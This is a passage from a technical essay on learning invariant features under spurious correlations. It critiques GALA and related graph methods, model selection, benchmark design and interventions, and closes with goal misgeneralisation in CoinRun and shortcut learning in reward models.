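$$\max \; I(\hat G_c; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat G_c \text{ maximising } I(\hat G_c^{\,p}; \hat G_c^{\,n} \mid Y), \qquad |\hat G_c^{\,p}| \le s_c.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The superscripts $p$ and $n$ mark subgraphs from the positive and negative sets, and $s_c$ is the size of the true invariant subgraph. If the two graphs are independent draws from a class, the mutual information in the constraint is zero for any choice of subgraph. The formula therefore makes sense only as shorthand for the similarity that the training penalty measures.

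If the assistant model predicts from colour in the two-bit example, it divides the examples into the same two sets as EIIL, but GALA then compares subgraphs between the sets instead of running IRM. Two examples of the same class from opposite sets never have the same colour but have the same shape 62.5% of the time, so GALA keeps shape.

### Results on synthetic graphs and molecules

The synthetic experiments use three classes. The invariant feature is a small motif (a "house", a "cycle" or a "crane"), and the spurious feature is the base graph it is attached to. Each dataset has two settings, $\{a, b\}$, for how strongly the motif and the base correlate with the label. In a fraction $1-a$ of the graphs, noise makes the motif and label independent, so they match only a third of the time. A classifier that identified the motif perfectly would therefore score about 87% at $a = 0.8$ and 80%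 at $a = 0.7$. In the test data, the base is unrelated to the label.

| Method | Motif 0.8, base 0.6 | Motif 0.8, base 0.7 | Motif 0.8, base 0.9 | Motif 0.7, base 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 42.7% |
| GREA (generates environments) | 82.9% | 82.7% | 50.3% | 39.0% |
| GIL (infers environments) | 83.5% | 82.7% | 51.8% | 40.1% |
| DisC | 60.5% | 54.3% | 45.1% | 39.4% |
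| CIGA | 84.0% | 83.2% | 57.9% | 43.6% |
| GALA | 84.3% | 83.7% | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| Oracle (reference model) | 84.7% | 85.4% | 84.3% | 78.4% |

GREA, GIL and CIGA do well when the motif is the stronger predictor and badly when the base is. DisC should do well in the last two columns but doesn't. Chen and colleagues attribute this to DisC destroying too much of what the network has learned. GALA is the only method that does well throughout, and it beats CIGA by almost 29 percentage points at {0.7, 0.9}.

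GALA's improvement is smaller on real molecules. Chen and colleagues tested it on six datasets from DrugOOD, a benchmark for predicting how strongly drugs bind to their targets when the test molecules come from new assays or have new scaffolds or sizes. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On all six datasets, GALA had the best average score of any method except the oracle. It beat ERM by 0.8 to 3.8 points but scored 7 to 20 points below the oracle. On a version of Colored MNIST that turns each image into a graph, GALA's accuracy was 68.9% and ERM's was 21.6%.

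### Both processes satisfy the assumptions

The spurious feature varies in both processes of the two-bit example, so both satisfy variation sufficiency. Colour is the stronger predictor in all four environments (80% and 90% against 75% in process 1, and 85% against 80% and 70% in process 2), so both also satisfy variation consistency, even on the stricter reading. But the two processes have the same pooled distribution and different invariant features.

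The same holds for any two different pooled error rates between 0 and ½. One can keep either rate fixed and split the other into slightly lower and higher values. A small enough split doesn't change the order of the strengths, so both versions satisfy the assumptions. Variation consistency removes the exact tie, but every other case remains as ambiguous as before.

To choose between colour and shape, we would need to know whether the invariant feature is the stronger or the weaker predictor. CIGA assumes that it is always the stronger one, which rules out process 1 and selects colour. DisC assumes that it is always the weaker one, which rules out process 2 and selects shape. GALA is presented as needing neither assumption. But its assistant, its division of the data and its selected subgraph all depend on the pooled data, so they have the same distribution under both processes. With an assistant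 that follows colour, GALA keeps shape under both processes and is wrong about process 2, while CIGA keeps colour under both and is wrong about process 1.

Chen and colleagues do discuss the case in which the invariant subgraph is stronger. They argue that an assistant model trained on such data learns both subgraphs, so the positive set contains mostly graphs in which the invariant subgraph predicts well, and the negative set contains mostly graphs in which the spurious one does. They note that the similarity measured by GALA can't exceed that measured by CIGA, and say that the two are equal for the true invariant subgraph.

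This doesn't work for process 2. The best possible assistant uses both features, but its predictions still match colour whenever the two disagree, so it errs only when colour, the invariant feature, is wrong. Examples of the same class from opposite sets never share a colour, so choosing colour makes GALA's similarity as low as possible instead of equal to CIGA's.

The paper's stronger result, Corollary 3.6, is that no algorithm can succeed on two-piece graphs in general if either assumption is missing. Both assumptions are therefore necessary, at least for a guarantee that covers every such dataset, but the corollary doesn't establish that they are sufficient.

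### Where the remaining information comes from

The theorem that guarantees GALA's success has a further condition, numbered (iii). It requires the positive and negative sets to be such that

$$I(G_s^{\,p}; G_s^{\,n} \mid Y) = 0,$$

where $G_s^{\,p}$ and $G_s^{\,n}$ are the most predictive spurious subgraphs in the two sets. Read in terms of similarity, this means that the spurious pieces on the two sides have nothing in common once we fix the label. When the assistant follows colour, the condition holds in process 1, where examples of one class from opposite sets never share a colour. It fails in process 2, where shape is spurious and matches the label in 75% of both sets. Condition (iii) therefore decides between the processes, but checking it requires knowing which feature is spurious.

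Chen and colleagues describe condition (iii) as an implication of variation sufficiency. But variation sufficiency requires only that the true environments differ, and a difference as small as 80% versus 90% would satisfy it. It doesn't guarantee that an assistant trained on pooled data will find a division that separates the spurious pieces completely.

The theorem also assumes that every invariant subgraph has the same known size, $s_c$. If the spurious subgraph is always much larger, this assumption may be enough to rule it out, regardless of correlation strengths. But the size limit can't explain the results on synthetic graphs, because there the software gives every edge a weight instead of selecting a fixed share of the edges. It does the same for DrugOOD.

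What the assistant learns matters more in practice. Chen and colleagues usually choose the assistant with the best training performance, to encourage it to fit the dominant pattern. They measured how well each piece predicted the label in the positive and negative sets, and report that the motif's link to the label stayed stable even when the motif was the stronger predictor. An ideal assistant would not produce this result, because its errors would be the cases in which the motif predicted the wrong label. The trained assistants may therefore have relied on the base even when the motif predicted better, perhaps because the base was easier to learn. If so, the method would depend on the assumption behind LfF and JTT rather than on variation consistency.

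The validation data also supply information. For the synthetic graphs, Chen and colleagues lowered $b$ by 0.2 in the validation set, but not below ⅓, the level at which the base is uninformative. At {0.7, 0.9}, the base matches the label in 90% of training graphs but only 70% of validation graphs, while the motif matches it in about 80% of both sets. The better predictor is therefore the base in training but the motif in validation. The same reversal happens at {0.8, 0.9}, and in the other two datasets the motif is the better predictor in both sets. Choosing the model with the best validation accuracy therefore favours the motif in all four datasets. In the graph version of Colored MNIST, the validation images have the same reversed colours as the test images.

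Validation accuracy determined when training stopped, how strong GALA's penalty was and how many times examples from the smaller set were repeated. The comparison is still fair, since ERM and CIGA used the same validation data and failed at {0.7, 0.9}. Validation data can only help to choose among the models a method produces, and at that setting those methods seem to have produced none that relied mainly on the motif. But a validation set in which the spurious link is weaker amounts to a second environment with a known label, which is information beyond the pooled training data.

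The motif is also the invariant piece in all four synthetic datasets, so a method with a built-in preference for motifs would succeed on all of them. Exchanging the roles of the motif and the base would not require new training data. Each training set comes from a single setting $\{a, b\}$ that stands for a mixture of environments, and only the validation and test sets make the motif stable and the base unstable.

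One could therefore keep the training graphs from {0.7, 0.9} and test on graphs where the base still matches the label 90% of the time but the motif is uninformative. A model that followed the motif would score about 33%, and one that followed the base about 90%. This would be the graph counterpart of Lin and colleagues' MCOLOR test and would show how much of GALA's success depends on whether the motif or the base is invariant.

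### Later methods for graphs

Later work has mostly replaced assumptions about correlation strength with other assumptions. *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) objects that these strengths are often unknown and can change arbitrarily. Its method, EQuAD, assumes instead that the spurious subgraph is larger than the invariant one. If so, most of a graph's nodes belong to the spurious subgraph. EQuAD first trains a network without labels to produce a summary of each graph that shares as much information as possible with the graph's nodes, so the summary mainly describes the spurious subgraph. EQuAD then measures how well the summary predicts each label and trains a new network whose features are unrelated to those predictions.

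The size assumption can settle the ambiguity because we can observe which piece of a graph is larger. If colour were larger than shape, the assumption would rule out process 2 and leave process 1. Yao and colleagues support the assumption with the example of molecules, whose biochemical properties usually depend on a small functional group. Their theorem requires the spurious piece to be larger than the invariant one by a factor that depends on how clearly each node's representation reflects its own piece. If a property depends on the whole scaffold, EQuAD would presumably discard the wrong part.

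On the two-piece graphs, EQuAD's accuracy was 75.8% at {0.8, 0.9} and 72.0% at {0.7, 0.9}. Yao and colleagues also ran GALA without repeating examples from the smaller set, and its accuracy fell to 62.3% and 49.7%. Most of GALA's advantage over CIGA at {0.7, 0.9} therefore depends on that repetition. Chen and colleagues explain that when the assistant makes very few errors, the negative set is too small for a useful comparison.

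A follow-up method, LIRS, addresses a weakness of the size assumption. *Learning Graph Invariance by Harnessing Spuriosity* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that EQuAD's summary captures more of the invariant subgraph as that subgraph grows. LIRS therefore discourages the summary from describing the invariant nodes, which requires knowing which nodes those are. It estimates them with another model and accepts the estimate if removing those nodes lowers the predicted probability of the correct label by more than a set amount. But this check only shows that the model uses those nodes, and their relation to the label may still be unstable. If a model relied on colour, removing colour would change its predictions under both processes.

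*Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta, 2025) proves that the spurious part can carry more information about the label than the invariant part, less, or the same amount. Its method, RIG, tries to maximise redundant information, which is the information about the label that both parts contain. In the two-bit example, the redundant information is 0.189 bits, which is all the information that shape provides, because adding noise to colour can produce a predictor as good as shape. The amount is the same whichever feature is invariant, so redundancy alone can't distinguish process 1 from process 2.

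Gui, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reject the premise that graph methods must do without environment labels. They argue that the assumptions behind methods that don't use them may be harder to satisfy than the need for the labels, which they say are commonly available for graph datasets. Their method, LECI, trains one network to select a subgraph, a second to predict the environment from that subgraph, and a third to predict the target label from the rest of the graph. The first network is trained to make both predictions fail.

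LECI also requires every part of the graph outside the invariant subgraph to be related to the environment, a condition similar to variation sufficiency, and the invariant subgraphs to be equally common in every environment. But LECI can use environment labels to compare the environments directly, and Gui and colleagues name DrugOOD as a benchmark that supplies these labels. GALA's DrugOOD experiments therefore did not use environment labels that already existed.

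## Consequences for generalisation outside the training distribution

GALA's validation graphs were informative because they came from a different distribution than the training graphs. Most people who train a model don't have such data. They choose between candidate models using held-out data, which the learner didn't train on but which comes from the same distribution as the training data, so it can't show which features will stay reliable in other distributions.

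### Choosing a model by held-out accuracy

Suppose someone trains several networks on the pooled two-bit data. Each network predicts the shared value when shape and colour agree, and follows shape in a fraction $s$ of the cases where they disagree. Its held-out accuracy is

$$0.85 - 0.10\,s$$

under either process, so the best score goes to the network that follows colour most closely. That network is the right choice under process 2, but under process 1 it does far worse than guessing once the link between colour and label reverses.

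In other cases the candidates fit the data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with similar held-out accuracy. This is a problem when the predictors behave differently on other data. One of the paper's examples is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average duration of an infection $D$. Early case counts grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so they determine only this difference. A rate of 0.2 per day fits $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ days, but also $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ days. About 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and less than 5% in the second. In the simulations, the forecast depended on the initial value of $D$ in the optimisation.

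Genetic risk scores have the same problem. Neighbouring variants are often almost perfectly correlated, so a score can use any of them, whether or not it is the one that affects the trait. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure that used different variants from each cluster of correlated variants. The scores' accuracy was about the same for British participants but varied much more for others, and the rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135.

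Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, which differed only in the random seed used in training, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images didn't predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

Retraining with new seeds is therefore an easy way to detect underspecification. But agreement between seeds does not rule out reliance on a spurious feature, because the models trained on the pooled two-bit data may all use colour. D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a separate, "structural" failure, in which the most accurate predictor on the training distribution uses the spurious feature.

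### Choosing a model with several environments

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods on seven image datasets with known environments. They trained 45,900 networks and chose among settings in three different ways. On Colored MNIST, the choice of selection method mattered more than the choice between ERM and IRM:

| Data used to choose settings | ERM | IRM |
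|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from all training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

These figures are averages over the three environments, each used once as the test, which explains the 52%. When the test environment is the one with reversed colours, a network that relies on colour scores about 10%. When it is one of the other two, the training data includes the reversed environment, so colour agrees with the label only about half the time in the training data. Shape is then the better predictor, and the network scores about 75%. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is 53%.

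IRM with the first selection method did no better than ERM, although it had the environment labels. Some of its settings presumably produced networks that relied on shape, as the 70.2% in the last row suggests, but these had lower held-out accuracy. Holding out whole environments doesn't necessarily solve this. For example, a colour rule scores 80% and 90% on the two training environments, while a shape rule scores 75% on both, so the colour rule has higher average and worst-case accuracy. The change in its accuracy between environments is a warning sign, but a selection rule based only on the level of accuracy ignores it.

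Averaged over all seven datasets, no method beat ERM's accuracy by more than one percentage point under any rule for choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing settings is itself a learning problem that requires an assumption about how test data relate to training data, and that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. They don't conclude that the other methods are useless.

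To check whether the environments differ enough to be useful, Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring the range of each feature's correlation with the label across environments, then taking the median over all features. A low median suggests that invariance methods may have little variation to use. But the median can miss a single feature that varies a lot, and a high median doesn't guarantee that every spurious feature varies.

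### Benchmarks on which both accuracies rise together

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found a precise linear trend between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on a different one, across a wide range of models and datasets. If this trend held everywhere, being unable to identify invariant features would matter little in practice, because one could pick the model with the best held-out accuracy.

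The two-bit example shows how such a trend can arise even when models rely on a spurious feature. Under process 1, let $c$ be the rate at which colour agrees with the label in the new environment. A network that follows shape in a fraction $s$ of disagreements has an accuracy there of

$$c + s\,(0.75 - c).$$

If $c$ is above 75%, following colour improves accuracy in both the old and the new environment, so the two accuracies rise together. The relation reverses only if $c$ falls below 75%. The networks that rely most on the spurious feature would therefore score highest in a test environment with $c = 0.8$.

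Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make the general version of this argument in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that the positive trend disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show the trend, so they consider those datasets unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* likewise recommends tasks in which the spurious correlation reverses or becomes much weaker.

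A positive overall trend can also hide a group of examples with a negative one. Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in 85% of the new data, and 10% of the time in the rest. The average is 78%, so following colour helps overall, but it is wrong 90% of the time in the smaller group. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups with a method called OODSelect. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched for test examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. To guard against chance patterns, they checked each selection on models not used in the search.

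In chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 on all the images but −0.60 on a selected 77% of them. In PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a negative correlation was found only in about 6% of the images.

The two-bit example suggests that the size of these groups may not be a reliable measure of how much harm spurious features cause.

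In process 2, colour is the right feature, and networks that follow colour do better than those that follow shape on held-out data with no shift. If we remove about half of the examples in which only colour matches the label, almost 90% of the data remains, but the colour networks now do slightly worse than the shape networks. This is only because the selection over-represents labelling mistakes.

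Salaudeen and colleagues checked that the examples models most often misclassify don't produce a negative correlation, but this doesn't cover mistakes that one feature happens to match. Running OODSelect on held-out data from the training distribution would show how much of the effect occurs without a shift. Their metadata provide some independent evidence. For example, a group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common in the selected X-rays (68%) than in the full set (61%).

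### Exchanging the roles of the features

A good benchmark score shows that a method's assumption fits that benchmark. To learn more, one can run the method on paired datasets, as Lin and colleagues did with MCOLOR:

1. Build a training set in which two features predict the label.
2. Build two test sets. In one, the first feature keeps its relation to the label and the second loses it. In the other, the roles are reversed.
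3. Train and tune the method without using either test set, and report both accuracies.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a dataset in which X-rays of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If every collapsed lung in a training set came with a tube and no healthy lung did, the labels for "collapsed lung" and "chest tube" would be identical. The same model would then be a candidate for both tasks, and a hospital could reasonably want either. On test images that show one without the other, the model's accuracies on the two tasks must add up to 100%. A model that scores 90% at finding collapsed lungs on those images would score 10% at finding tubes.

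The pair of scores shows which feature the method favours, so a user can judge whether that suits the task. A low score on one side isn't necessarily a defect, since a lung detector doesn't need to find tubes. A method with informative environment labels should be able to do well on both sides.

Pretraining makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the environments in standard benchmarks are not well separated, and suggests that the benchmarks may be too easy for large models because similar images were in the pretraining data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that pretrained weights can leak information about the test data, and recommends testing on several environments instead of one.

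### Labelled examples from a shifted distribution

When the shift is large, a few new labels can be enough to choose between the two processes. Suppose the spurious feature's agreement rate has fallen to 10%. When shape and colour disagree in the new environment, shape is right 96% of the time under process 1, and colour is right 98% of the time under process 2. One labelled example where they disagree is therefore strong evidence, and ten random examples will almost certainly include several.

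Smaller shifts take more labels to detect. If colour's rate has only fallen from 85% to 80%, it takes about 250 examples for the difference to reach twice its standard error. And if a feature hasn't shifted yet, such as a marking that both the old and the new hospital use, we can't tell from the new labels whether it will shift later.

Finally, like GALA's validation graphs, new labels can only help to choose among the available candidates.

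### Unlabelled data and diverse predictors

D-BAT and DivDis try to supply better candidates by training several predictors that all fit the labelled training data but differ on unlabelled inputs from the target environment. D-BAT encourages a new predictor to disagree with the earlier one on every target input, while DivDis encourages the predictors' outputs to be statistically independent.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) analyses a simple case in which the first predictor uses the spurious feature. The outcome depends on how often the spurious and the right feature indicate the same class in the unlabelled data. If they never agree, the right predictor disagrees with the first one everywhere, and D-BAT finds it. If they agree half the time, D-BAT favours the exact opposite of the first predictor, which contradicts the training labels. A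 version of DivDis that trains its predictors one after another finds the right predictor only when the two features agree exactly half the time. Each method therefore assumes a particular rate of agreement between the features in the target data.

In the two-bit example, the unlabelled data usually can't settle the choice without target labels. With balanced classes, unlabelled inputs reveal only how often shape and colour agree. If they agree 30% of the time, process 1 can produce this with a colour rate of 10%, and process 2 can produce it with a shape rate of about 21%. Only process 2 can produce agreement below 25% or above 75%, so a rate in either range would rule out process 1. Otherwise, the choice requires labels, and DivDis uses a few in its final step to choose among its predictors.

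Older methods for using unlabelled target data make the input representations from the two environments similar. According to *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), this often aligns spurious attributes such as background or colour instead of the causal features. Training a model on its own labels for the target data is also risky, because a spurious feature can lead to wrong labels that later training reinforces.

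A more modest use of unlabelled data is to estimate how accurate a model will be in the new environment. *ODP Bench* (2025) found that most current estimation methods do well on synthetic corruptions such as blur or noise but generally fail on natural shifts.

### Interventions

An experimenter can change a feature and see whether the label changes. In the card version of process 2, someone sorts cards by ink colour. If we make a card red before the sorting, it goes into the red pile 85% of the time. Under process 1, changing the colour has no effect, and the card is equally likely to go into either pile. About eight cards are enough for the difference between 85% and 50% to reach twice its standard error.

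Data augmentation looks similar but doesn't provide the same information. Recolouring training images at random while keeping their old labels forces a network to rely on shape. This is correct under process 1 but not under process 2, where changing the colour should have changed the label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features, which helps if the removed features are spurious. Editing an input and observing a trained model's output shows which features the model uses, but not which ones it should use.

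Many interventions are impractical or unethical, and some change more than the experimenter intended. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues therefore suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when designing benchmarks.

### Paired observations

Sometimes the data contain two observations of the same thing under different conditions, such as a robot's workspace filmed by two cameras. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SplitJEPA*, prove that such pairs can separate what stays the same from what varies. Let $z_H$ be the factors that both observations in a pair share, and $z_L$ the factors that may differ. Their method first learns to predict one representation from another. Under the assumption that the underlying factors follow certain Gaussian dynamics, this recovers all of them up to a rotation, which may still mix the two groups. The part of the representation meant to be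 invariant is then

$$r_H = A_{11} z_H + A_{12} z_L,$$

and the aim is to make $A_{12}$ zero. Within a pair, $z_H$ cancels, so the difference in $r_H$ is $A_{12}$ times the difference in $z_L$. If $r_H$ has to be the same for both observations in every pair, and the pairs between them vary $z_L$ in every direction, $A_{12}$ must be zero.

This resembles Zhou and colleagues' condition that environments must differ in every spurious direction, and it fails in a similar way. If the camera angle and the lighting always change together in a fixed proportion, some combination of the two never changes and can be mistaken for invariant content. Weak variation is also a problem. Hua and colleagues show that if the mean squared difference in $r_H$ within pairs is at most $\varepsilon$, and every direction of $z_L$ has a mean squared change of at least $\mu$, then the size of $A_{12}$ is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\mu}$.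 With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 0.1 for $\mu = 1$, but for $\mu = 0.01$ it is 1, which is no restriction when $r_H$ has a single dimension.

The theorem doesn't involve a label, so "invariant" here means shared within a pair, and whoever forms the pairs decides what is shared. Pairing images of the same digit in two colours leads to a representation of shape, while pairing images of different digits in the same colour leads to a representation of colour.

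### Human instructions and pretrained models

The easiest way to choose between shape and colour is to ask someone who knows the task. One sentence from that person is enough in the two-bit example, and in the epidemic model a doctor's knowledge that infections last ten days also determines the value of $\beta$.

Telling a model which features to ignore works less well if nobody can name them. For example, AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that people have not been able to identify. An instruction may also be wrong, or hard to translate into a constraint on pixels.

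A pretrained model is not a reliable substitute for such knowledge. It has learned from data covering many more conditions than a typical training set, so its preference for shape over colour in digits may well reflect real evidence, but that preference can still be wrong for a particular task, as it would be on MCOLOR. It can also be partly accidental. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The models all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test, but the correlation between a model's gender associations for various professions and the actual share of women in them ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and depended significantly on the pretraining seed.

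*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on cases with spurious correlations. The best model scored 37.9%. Newer models may do much better, but a higher score would show only that the features they rely on work for the cases in the benchmark.

### Learned goals and reward models

The same ambiguity arises when a system learns from rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation and describe it as a failure of robustness outside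 the training distribution.

The simpler argument that the same input gives the same output applies to CoinRun, which Lin and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover directly because the theorem is about labels and pooled environments. A reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end are equal in every training level. An agent gathers its own data by acting, but whatever it does, it gets the same rewards in both cases. No training algorithm can therefore reliably produce a coin-seeking agent from one reward and an end-seeking agent from the other. Which of the two emerges depends on the algorithm and the network, so the argument doesn't predict it. The argument also stops applying once some training levels have the coin in a different place.

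Reward models, which learn from human judgements to score an AI system's answers, are a less clear-cut case. Developers use the scores to train that system. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) attributes part of the poor generalisation of reward models for answers about images to spurious correlations. The models had learned shortcuts that use only the text, which worked on data like the training data but failed on other data. A training method designed to counter these shortcuts raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5% across six tests where the data differed from the training data.

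How far the impossibility result applies to reward models depends on why they fail. If people judge a given image, question and answer the same way in every environment, then enough data covering every kind of input would determine the right scores, and a text shortcut would result from too little data or too little variety. In the two-bit example, by contrast, the relation between the features and the label changes between environments, so more pooled data can't help. This harder problem arises for reward models if groups of raters follow different standards and nobody records which group judged which answer. The CoinRun problem arises if the text and the image support the same verdict in every training example.

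Developers of reward models can intervene more easily than someone studying disease or house prices. They can replace the image, keep the text, and ask a person to judge the answer again.
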